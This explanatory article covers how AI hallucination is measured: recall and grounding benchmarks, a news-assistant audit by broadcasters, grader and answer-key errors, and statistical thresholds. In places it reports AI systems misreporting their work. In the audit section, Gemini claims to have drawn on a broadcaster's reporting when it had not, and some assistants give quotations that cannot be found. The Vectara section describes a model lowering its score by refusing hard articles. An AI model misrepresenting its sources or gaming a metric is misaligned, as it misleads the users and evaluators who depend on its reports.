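Smaller models did worse, with GPT-5-nano averaging 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly 80%. The team left out Gemini with search because its judge couldn't open the links that Gemini returned.

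Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, where a model without it has to recall exact references. It helped less in law. The rate rose slightly with search for Opus 4.5 on programming and GPT-5.2 on legal cases, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Outside programming, Opus 4.5's 30% means that about 30% of the sampled claims failed, not that 30% of its replies contained an error. If failures were independent, a reply with five sampled claims would have an 83% chance of containing at least one failed claim. The real share of replies with a failed claim is probably lower because failures cluster, but it can't be below 30% if every reply contributes the same number of claims.

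For the research questions, the team also published separate failure rates for the two checks:

| Model | Source doesn't exist as cited | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

A source that doesn't exist can't support a claim, so nearly all the failures in the middle column should also appear in the right-hand one. Subtracting the middle column from the right-hand one gives a rough estimate of how often a model cited a real source that didn't support its claim. With search, this share fell from about 45% to 23% for Opus 4.5. Search nearly stopped GPT-5.2 from citing papers that don't exist, but its share of real sources that didn't support the claim hardly changed, from 46% to 45%.

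The researchers suggest this is because the models may have described papers without reading them. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedia-style pages. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read, so for a researcher who needs the original paper, that advantage may be smaller than the table shows.

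### Why errors grow during some conversations

In legal, research and medical conversations, the hallucination rate rose in later turns. A model receives the whole conversation each time it replies, including its own earlier mistakes, and the researchers think it builds on them. As evidence, they counted how many of the incorrect references in a model's first reply to a research question reappeared later in the conversation. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

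These counts support the explanation, but it probably doesn't account for the whole rise, since at least four out of five bad references never reappeared. The questions may also get harder. The model that plays the user is instructed to ask specific follow-ups that build on what came before, and a specific question about a court case is more likely to concern a detail that the tested model hasn't learned. Asking a model the third question in a new conversation would help separate the two causes.

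Programming conversations, by contrast, had fewer hallucinations in later turns. They tend to begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer chances to make things up. The effect of a conversation's length therefore depends on whether later questions call for new facts or for work on material already in the conversation.

### Reasoning effort and obscure facts

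More reasoning effort had mixed effects. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% with reasoning off, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting, but the number of its claims available for checking rose from 1,184 at low effort to 1,454 at high. The number of false claims among them therefore rose from roughly 550 to 650, even though the rate fell slightly. The number of claims in the full replies may have grown more, since the team took at most five from each reply.

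The researchers also ran a separate test with 350 short questions to see when models admit ignorance. Some questions were about things that don't exist, such as a painting called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by a made-up artist. Others were about real but obscure things, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations or the dimensions of "Surface 6", a work by Abir Karmakar from a local gallery. Models declined to answer more often when the subject was invented and hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure. The researchers hypothesize that an obscure work leaves enough traces in the training data to prompt an answer, but too few to make it correct.

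The programming results fit this pattern. GPT-5 without reasoning invented something in 29% of its replies about Python, but in more than 60% of those about Elixir and Scala, which are much less widely used. Tests that use only invented names, like the one with made-up microbes, may therefore overstate how careful a model is. Users are more likely to ask about real microbes that few people have studied, and these models guessed more often about those.

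## How is accuracy measured when a model is given documents or web search?

Companies often connect a model to their own files or to a search engine so that it can look facts up instead of recalling them. In a common arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model can still misuse what it receives. Even with search, about 30% of the claims HalluHard sampled from Claude Opus 4.5 failed its check. The simplest way to study this problem is to give a model one document, ask for a summary and compare the summary with the document.

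### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, introduced a harder version of its summarisation test in late 2025, after ranking models on their summaries for about two years. It instructs each model to summarise an article in no more than a fifth of its length, without inference or outside knowledge. If the article is unreadable or too thin to summarise, the model should say so in a set sentence.

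A separate program, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares the summary with the article and produces a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. It then calculates

hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / articles the model summarised

answer rate = articles the model summarised / all articles.

A summary that HHEM flags for one invented figure counts the same as a summary that is invented from start to finish.

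Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, so a model can lower its rate by refusing difficult articles. Suppose a model would hallucinate when summarising 100 articles out of 1,000. If it refuses 50 articles, including 40 of those 100, its rate falls from 10% to 60/950, or about 6%. To expose this, Vectara also publishes the answer rate, the share of articles a model summarises. Its launch chart of the 25 best models left out any with an answer rate below 95%, a threshold the model in this example would just meet.

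Vectara's old test had 1,000 articles, and the best models all scored near the top. The new one has about 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 English words), on subjects that include law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are simple, such as a journalist's account of panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a technical manual that explains which pins on a chip determine how a device starts up. The larger set also reduces sampling error: for a model with a 10% hallucination rate, the margin of error falls from about 1.9 points either way to about 0.7. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it hard for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

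Hallucination rates were much higher on the new articles than on the old ones, so a model's rates before and after the change aren't comparable. When the new test launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the results still show that models can rank very differently on this test than on recall.

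### Why the ranking differs from rankings on recall

Gemini 3 Pro was among the best models at recalling facts, yet its hallucination rate was four times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. This is partly because every fact a model needs for a summary is in the article, so knowing fewer facts puts a small model at little disadvantage.

Background knowledge can even hurt a model's score here. A model trained on a lot of text about a chip may explain a pin's purpose when the manual doesn't, and this counts as a hallucination even if the explanation is true. Models that reason at length before answering may also draw more conclusions of their own, which Vectara's instructions forbid. Several of the models with hallucination rates above 10% were reasoning models, but the launch results don't show whether reasoning was the cause.

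Longer summaries also tend to raise the hallucination rate, as longer answers do on any measure that counts answers with at least one error. If errors were independent, a model with a 13.6% rate would score about 7% by writing summaries half as long. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length but doesn't adjust the hallucination rate for it.

The test also doesn't measure whether a summary is good. A program that copied the first sentence of every article would have a hallucination rate close to zero, but its summaries would be of little use. HHEM also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's own researchers, examines its weaknesses and proposes an alternative called FaithJudge.

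### The FACTS Benchmark Suite

Google's FACTS tests, some of whose scores appeared earlier, put grounding beside three other abilities. Google DeepMind (2025) and Kaggle introduced the full suite in December 2025, adding three tests to an existing one on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro led the launch results:

| Part | What the model receives | What it has to do | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A question and a long document | Answer from the document alone | 69.0% |
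| Multimodal | A question and an image | Describe or interpret the image correctly | 46.1% |
| Parametric | A question | Recall the answer | 76.4% |
| Search | A question and a search tool | Find the information and combine it | 83.8% |

The overall FACTS score is the plain average of the four parts:

(69.0 + 46.1 + 76.4 + 83.8) / 4 = 68.8.

The choice to weight all parts equally lowers Gemini 3 Pro's overall score considerably. Without the image questions, its average would be about 76%. A law firm that doesn't use a model on images would learn more from the grounding score than from the overall score.

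Language models grade the answers. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* names Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as the main judges. For the first version of the grounding test, Google used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each from a different company. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead*, that version had 1,719 examples, and an answer had to address the user's request adequately and be fully supported by the document.

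The first condition closes the gap in Vectara's test, because a safe but useless reply fails. This means that subtracting a grounding score from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate. If a model scores 69% under such rules, some of the other 31% of its answers may be accurate but miss the point of the question.

Google released 3,513 of the suite's examples to the public, as VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* reports, and Kaggle holds the rest privately. The published scores are averages over both sets. If a developer trained a model on the public questions, its score would rise only on those questions. Averaging would dilute the increase, so comparing the two separate scores would be a better check for contamination.

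Cheng and colleagues give a margin of error of ±2.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro's grounding score. That score is about five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, a larger drop than chance would normally produce if the older model's margin is similar. Vectara, using different documents and a different detector, also found Gemini 3 Pro weaker than a smaller, older Gemini model. These results make it fairly likely that Google improved the model's recall without improving its grounding.

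### Documents with a known answer key

When a test uses real documents, someone has to decide what each text supports, and the model may already have read the text in training. Roig avoided both problems by having a program fill a database with invented people, organisations and facts, then using fixed templates to turn the records into readable documents. The questions come from the same database, so a program can mark the answers without a human or language model as judge. Changing the random seed, the number that starts the process, produces a new set of documents that no model can have seen.

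Suppose one of the records is a lease for an imaginary company, Orvane Foods, with a monthly rent of $14,200 and no renewal date. A template turns the record into a lease agreement. The study's method allows three kinds of question about it:

- What rent does Orvane Foods pay? The answer is in one document.
- How many tenants pay more than $10,000? The model has to find and count the right documents.
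- What rent does Belcastle Textiles pay, or when does Orvane's lease come up for renewal? The documents contain no such tenant and no such date, so any specific answer is invented.

The answer key for the last kind is certain because the database of an invented world, unlike an encyclopedia, is complete, so a tenant who isn't in it doesn't exist. Roig defines a model's fabrication rate as the share of these unanswerable questions that the model gets wrong.

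The study covered 35 openly downloadable models and used 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them text that the models read. Roig ran most configurations eight times and tested inputs of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens (roughly 150,000 English words). For some of the models, the table gives the lowest fabrication rate achieved at each length, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
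|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1% | 3% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7% | 14% | 70% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12% | 17% | 28% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16% | 10% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | 39% | 43% |

At the shortest length, the median model fabricated about 25% of the time, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%. At 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%, but only 11 could take an input that long, and GLM 4.5, the best at the shorter lengths, wasn't one of them. Comparing each model with itself across lengths is therefore better evidence than the overall counts, and most models did fabricate more as the input grew. GLM 4.6 is the extreme case. It was among the better models at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000, a length it officially supports, it made up an answer to more than two thirds of the unanswerable questions.

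Accuracy fell most on questions that required several documents. Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy on these fell from 93% at the shortest input length to 61% at the longest, while its accuracy on single-document questions fell from 93% to 82%. Longer inputs in this study also contain more documents, with more similar names and figures to confuse, so the results can't show how much of the decline comes from length alone.

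Roig also varied temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each token. Many businesses set it to zero, hoping for more factual answers. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations of model, length and hardware, but a higher setting gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53%. The differences were usually small, with a median of about two points in overall accuracy at the shortest length, and choosing a better model made much more difference. At longer lengths, a temperature of zero also made some models far more likely to repeat themselves endlessly.

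The fabrication rate covers only questions that the documents can't answer. If one question in 20 were of that kind, a rate of 25% would mean about 1.25% of all answers were fabrications. The rate matters more to a lawyer who searches a contract for a clause that may not be there. The study also provides little evidence about the best current systems, because it included no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its documents were made from templates, so they were tidier than most office files.

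### A legal test with no credit for hallucinated work

In professional work, one invented fact can make a whole document unusable, so Harvey LAB-AA, the version of Harvey's legal benchmark mentioned earlier, gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination. A memo with 29 correct claims and one invented court case would score zero, whereas a claim-by-claim measure would give it 97%.

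The rule puts a ceiling on the total. If h is the share of a model's documents that contain a material hallucination, then

highest possible score = 1 − h.

A model that invents something material in 15% of its documents can't score above 85%, however good its legal analysis is. A low score could come from either weak analysis or excellent analysis with frequent inventions, so a firm deciding whether to buy a model can't tell from the score alone which problem the model has.

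The result also depends heavily on how "material" is interpreted. An invented precedent is clearly material, and a misspelled middle name in a list of directors probably isn't. A wrong date might be trivial in one contract and decisive in another. Under most scoring rules, a doubtful judgment like this changes the result by a fraction of a point, but here it can remove all the credit for a task.

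### How news organisations tested AI assistants

Most people use these models through products that automatically determine when to search and which pages to read. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested four such products on news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

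The organisers chose 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They didn't pick questions to trip the assistants up. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, after asking each assistant to use that broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their sites lifted the blocks for the test.

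Journalists rated the 2,709 usable answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They checked accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it attributed views to a broadcaster that the broadcaster had not expressed. They marked each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant accuracy issue was one that could materially mislead a reader.

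| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Serious accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, with the four assistants ranging from 18% to 22%. The 45% that news coverage usually quotes also includes answers that failed on sourcing. An answer could fail this way by giving no links, even if every sentence in it was true.

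Gemini also raises the overall rate; without it, about 34% of the answers would have had a significant issue. In 42% of its answers Gemini linked to no specific page, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify. For example, one answer to the Canadian broadcaster CBC cited "CBC News reports" in support of its account of the Los Angeles fires, but none of its five links led to CBC. The EBU suspects that the request to use a broadcaster's reporting may have led Gemini, in some of these cases, to claim it had done so when it hadn't. Most users don't make such a request, so they may see this fault less often.

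The BBC had run a similar test on the same four assistants about six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The samples were small (362 answers, then 237), but sampling error would not normally produce a 14-point fall. The fall in accuracy issues, from 31% to 25%, could easily be due to chance. The second set of questions also included fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants, so easier questions may explain part of the improvement.

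The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome. They compete with AI assistants for readers, they are asking regulators to act, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names prevents journalists from favouring one product over another, but it doesn't stop them from being strict with all four. The journalists also didn't rate articles by human reporters on the same scale, so the audit can't show how much worse the assistants are than an ordinary newspaper.

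The results are for old products, as ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. When it published the results, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in its coverage of an EBU event. The article also cites a Reuters Institute finding that 10% of people surveyed now use chatbots for news.

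A test from August 2026 was more favourable to chatbots. NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, wrote queries around false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Recognising a known falsehood is a different task from explaining the day's news, so these findings don't show that the problems from 2025 have gone away. Search may be especially helpful with a known falsehood if someone has already published a correction.

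### Which errors search fixes and which remain

Search helps most when a model lacks a fact that a web page states plainly. In HalluHard, search sharply reduced citations of papers that don't exist. In the EBU audit, answers to straightforward factual questions had the fewest problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake.

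The earthquake question was hard because the death toll kept changing, so a model that finds articles from different days has to identify the latest figure. Assistants often got this kind of question wrong. Asked about bird flu, Copilot told the BBC that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006. Three assistants named Francis as the current Pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Some of these errors may have occurred because the assistant didn't search at all. The journalists could see only the finished answer and its links, so they couldn't always tell whether a search had failed or had never been run.

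Other errors came from misreading a good source. Gemini said that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described them as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation. Perplexity gave the BBC three quotations about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. It had reworded one, and the journalists couldn't find the other two anywhere.

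An assistant can also choose an unsuitable source and report its contents accurately. Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla's unpopularity on a satirical column without saying that it was satire, and Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. A test such as Vectara's can't detect this kind of mistake because it supplies the document and checks only whether the summary matches it, so an answer that faithfully repeated the satire would pass.

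Assistants can also go wrong when a search finds nothing. Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found no coverage on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. As with the question about the missing tenant, the right response is to say that the source doesn't cover the matter. The assistants rarely held back in this way, refusing to answer only 17 of the audit's 3,113 questions, which included extra ones that some broadcasters added.

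## How far can the graders and answer keys be trusted?

A score can be wrong even if the test is well designed. The answer key may contain errors, or the grader may mark a response incorrectly even when the key is right. The result can also depend on how the tester words the prompt, or on whether the model saw the questions in training.

### Wrong answer keys

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut OpenAI's set of short factual questions from 4,326 to 1,000. The team, from Google, removed questions for these reasons:

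| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a source page with another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Closely resembles another question | 431 | 2,664 |
| Source website restricts AI developers' use of its pages | 809 | 1,855 |
| Too many questions on the topic or with that type of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Sources conflict, or the question is ambiguous | 145 | 1,073 |
| Leading models all answer it correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

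Most of the questions were cut for reasons other than wrong answers. Repetition was a bigger problem, with 119 questions in the original about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The 145 doubtful questions were 12% of those left at that stage, but that probably overstates the error rate in the original, because the team had chosen among similar questions by preferring ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. All three models are especially likely to be marked wrong on a question if its answer key is faulty.

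The team also fixed the grading of numerical answers. The key gives 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the original grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532. The new key accepts a range around most large numbers but still requires an exact match for small counts. Removing the doubtful questions had already raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0% to 56.5%, and the new key raised it to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. Dropping the easiest questions then lowered the score to 55.6%, close to the 55.1% on the original test.

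Other models' scores changed more, with GPT-4o losing 3.5 points and Claude Opus 4 losing 4.0. The choice of which questions to keep depended partly on mistakes made by GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model, which may explain part of these losses.

A second person validated every question and answer in *ListQA* (2026), a test of how well models recall lists of facts. An audit of 481 questions still found errors in eight, or 1.7%, with a margin of error from 0.8% to 3.2%. Most were ambiguous questions rather than false answers. HalluHard estimates that 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, which is near the top of that range.

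A few percent matters little for a weak model and a great deal for a strong one. If e is the share of questions with a wrong key, and the model never happens to give the key's wrong answer, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − e).

If e is 3%, a model that scores 40% has a true accuracy of about 41%, and faulty keys account for only 2% of its apparent mistakes. GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, which at the same e implies a true accuracy of 98%, with faulty keys accounting for about 60% of its apparent mistakes. A later model that made half as many real errors would score less than one point higher. A model could score above 97% only by reproducing some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it had found the same faulty web page or had trained on the answers.

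### When people and models disagree

Long answers and summaries have no ready-made key, so people have to label them, which is expensive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), labelling cost about $7.50 per claim. At that price, checking 30 claims in each of 1,000 answers would cost $225,000. Two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But the two worked from the passage that the first annotator had found, which made agreement easier than if each had searched alone.

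People also overlook errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 1,650 summaries that people had already labelled, using a language model to suggest further errors and human annotators to review the suggestions. The number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. The original labels had therefore missed nearly a quarter of the errors on the final list, and a grader scored against those labels would have lost marks for catching any of them.

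*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examined such disputes in two older collections of news summaries, with 235 and 1,600 examples, in which people had marked whether each summary agreed with its article. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary again. Two of the researchers then reviewed 141 cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree: all 41 from the smaller collection and the first 100 from the larger.

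| Who disagreed with the original label | Cases | Reviewers overturned the label |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 84 | 70 (83%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 35 | 26 (74%) |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 22 | 4 (18%) |

When both models' verdicts differed from the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 71% of cases in the smaller collection and 87% in the larger. They agreed in 43 of 44 cases where the models reported an error that the original annotators had not marked, and in 27 of 40 where the models found no error in a summary that the annotators had flagged. In the smaller collection, where the reviewers checked every disagreement, they changed 22 of the 235 labels, or 9%.

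The true share of wrong labels could be lower. The reviewers saw the models' explanations and the exact words the models objected to, and a plausible explanation can persuade people even if it is wrong. If the two reviewers couldn't agree, a majority of five votes decided the case, and two of those votes came from the models. A fairer test would have hidden the models' reasons from some of the reviewers. The true share could also be higher, because nobody rechecked the summaries on which both models agreed with the label, and some of those labels may be wrong too.

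The graders also differed in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the revised labels on 96% of the summaries in the smaller collection, and GPT-5 Mini agreed on 90%.

### How accurately do models find known errors?

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software-engineering researcher Martin Monperrus asked language models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the answers himself. This avoided disputes over labels, since he knows the subject better than anyone else. He reports testing 29 models, though his ranking lists 33. Thirteen made no errors, while OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. The errors included the wrong doctoral supervisor, research awards he never won and an interest in photography.

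This test uses one prompt about one person, so it is a weak basis for ranking models. It also favors short answers, as such tests usually do. GPT-5-nano made no errors, but its biography was the shortest, at an eighth the length of gpt-oss-20b's.

The test of graders is more useful. Monperrus gave five models each biography and a list of all the false statements he had found across the whole set, and asked which of those statements appeared in the text. Precision is the share of a grader's reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that it reports. F1 combines the two in the same way as SimpleQA's F-score. The last two columns below show what each grader's precision and recall would mean for texts containing 100 real errors.

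| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Total errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 36 | 128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 48 | 135 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 36 | 93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 100 | 134 |

An evaluator who replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 as the grader would report about 50% more errors in the same texts. Gemini 2.0 Flash comes closest to the correct number of errors, but only because its false alarms nearly cancel the errors it misses. A grader can therefore produce a believable average while misjudging many individual answers.

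The F1 of 0.93 applies to an easy version of the task, because the graders were given the list of errors. Monperrus points out that this method can't detect an error that isn't on the list. The task is more like marking short answers against a key than checking new claims against the web, which HalluHard's judge has to do.

Short answers can also be hard to grade. To find the difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had the SimpleQA grader mark the same replies ten times and read those with the most inconsistent marks. In one, the question was how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The answer key gives 200, and the model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. Other replies gave the right answer and then added unrelated details. Under the new instructions, the grader should ignore such additions and treat a reply that lists several candidates without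 choosing one as not attempted.

Evaluators also change graders as better ones appear. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna the grader for AA-Omniscience and two other tests. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points. The same update revised another test, so the effect of the new grader alone is unknown. The index also averages several tests, so scores on a single test could have changed by more than the index did.

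### Graders from the same family

A language model used as a grader may favor its own answers or those of another model from the same developer, perhaps because they share a style. The risk is greatest when the grader judges quality, such as which of two business reports has the better analysis, and smaller when it only checks a date against an answer key. Haas and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as their grader, and a Google model still came first.

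The usual remedy for graders' bias towards their own model family is a panel of graders from different companies. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one for AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google divide the checks, with one model deciding each. Artificial Analysis says that this reduces the bias but doesn't publish an estimate of how large it was.

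Suppose each grader adds three points to the scores of models from its own family. A single Claude grader would then score every Claude model three points too high. If a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini grader each handle a third of the checks, models from all three families gain one point, and the bias cancels out in comparisons among them. A DeepSeek model gains nothing, because no grader comes from its family, so it is left one point behind. A mixed panel therefore makes comparisons among the three companies' models fairer than comparisons with other developers' models.

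### The wording of the prompt

A model's overall score can stay nearly constant while its answers to individual questions change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) call this prompt multiplicity in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They tested 16 open models on eight sets of questions, changing the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as reordering the multiple-choice options.

Llama2-13B-Chat averaged 34.8% correct on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, and its accuracy typically varied by only 0.4 points between versions of the prompt. But it changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, and changed its answer at least once on 31%. The averages were stable because a model gained about as many correct answers as it lost when the prompt changed.

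One question concerned a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease. Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, even when the options were reordered. Llama3-8B, which was not fine-tuned to follow instructions, chose different drugs when the order changed. An ordinary test would record the same wrong answer for both models, but asking again with the options reordered would expose only Llama3-8B's mistake.

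The 61% is the share of questions for which any two versions of the prompt produced different answers, so it tends to rise as researchers try more versions. It doesn't mean that most answers change every time. The models were old and fairly small, and they did poorly on Med-HALT, where many of their answers may have been guesses. Frontier models are probably more consistent on questions they know well, but the study provides no evidence of this. Ganesh and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions to avoid the errors a model grader would have added.

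Jackson and colleagues repeated the full AA-Omniscience test ten times with a sample of models and found very little variation in the net score. This is good evidence that a single run is enough, but all the runs used the same instructions, so it doesn't show how different wording would affect the score.

### Contamination and private questions

Contamination means a model's training data included the test's questions or answers. The model can then repeat an answer without knowing much else about the subject. Evaluators therefore keep some or all of their questions private. Jackson and colleagues published only a tenth of the questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience.

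Publishing a few questions also makes it possible to compare models' scores on the public and private questions, as suggested earlier for FACTS. Artificial Analysis made this comparison for 86 models when it launched v1.1 in October 2026. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

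The result rules out a general advantage on the public questions, but there was little reason to expect one at launch. The company had just removed the questions it published with the first version, so the models had almost certainly finished training before the new public set came out. The close match mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. Jackson and colleagues chose the first version's public questions so that models' results would match those on the full set. If the company did so again, part of the agreement comes from how the questions were chosen. The check will be more informative for models trained after October 2026.

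An average over 86 models can also hide the effect of one model training on the public questions. If that training raised the model's public score by 15 points, the average difference would change by less than 0.2 points. Looking at each model separately would reveal this, but no comparison of the two sets can detect a leak that affects both equally. Evaluators have to send the private questions to any model that runs on its developer's computers, and a developer that kept them and trained on them could raise both scores together. The figures show no sign that any developer has done this, but they can't rule it out.

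### How large a gap between two models matters?

Suppose that model A gets 91% of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 89%. Many of the questions can't help to separate them, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. What counts is d, the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right. If n is the number of questions, the gap has to be larger than about

1.96 × √(d/n)

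before chance would produce it less than one time in 20 between equally good models. If A alone gets 60 questions right and B alone gets 40, d is 10%, and the threshold is 1.96 × √(0.10/1,000), or 2.0 points. The two-point lead is right on the borderline. Models that disagree on 30% of the questions would need a gap of 3.4 points.

Now suppose that 3% of the answer keys, or 30, are wrong. If both models give the true answer to those questions, both lose the same marks and the gap doesn't change. But if A gives the key's false answer and B gives the true one, A gets a mark that B should have received, so each such question moves the gap by two marks.

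| What happens on the 30 faulty questions | False lead for A | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| The faults affect both models equally | 0 | 2.0 points |
| On six, A gives the false answer and B the true one | 1.2 points | 3.2 points |
| On all 30, A gives the false answer and B the true one | 6.0 points | 8.0 points |

The last row is very unlikely unless A has trained on the answer key. For two strong models on a test like this, a lead of less than two points means little, and one of more than about three is probably real. The threshold should be higher for the largest gap on a leaderboard of 50 models, since some large gaps will appear there by chance.

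On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of questions correctly, OpenAI's o3 51.6% and GPT-5 50.9%. Gemini's 4.4-point lead over GPT-5 is above the 3.4-point threshold that applies if the two models disagree on 30% of the questions, and the cleaned answer key makes it less likely that errors in the key produced the lead. The 0.7-point difference between o3 and GPT-5 could easily be chance. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, so the threshold is 1.1 points for models that disagree on 10% of them. The one-point steps between Claude Fable 5.2's three highest effort settings are therefore too small to interpret.

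## Do scoring rules encourage models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why language models hallucinate. Pre-training produces models that make some false statements even if all the training text is true. Later training fails to remove these errors, partly because most tests award no points for "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. They first made this argument in September 2025 and later published a version in *Nature*.

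### The inequality behind the first reason

The first reason rests on the sorter of true statements from false ones described earlier. Suppose it faces a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the same source as the training text and half false ones picked at random. Then

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × sorter's error rate − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. The sorter accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the gap between the total probability it gives the accepted statements and their total probability in the source of the training text.

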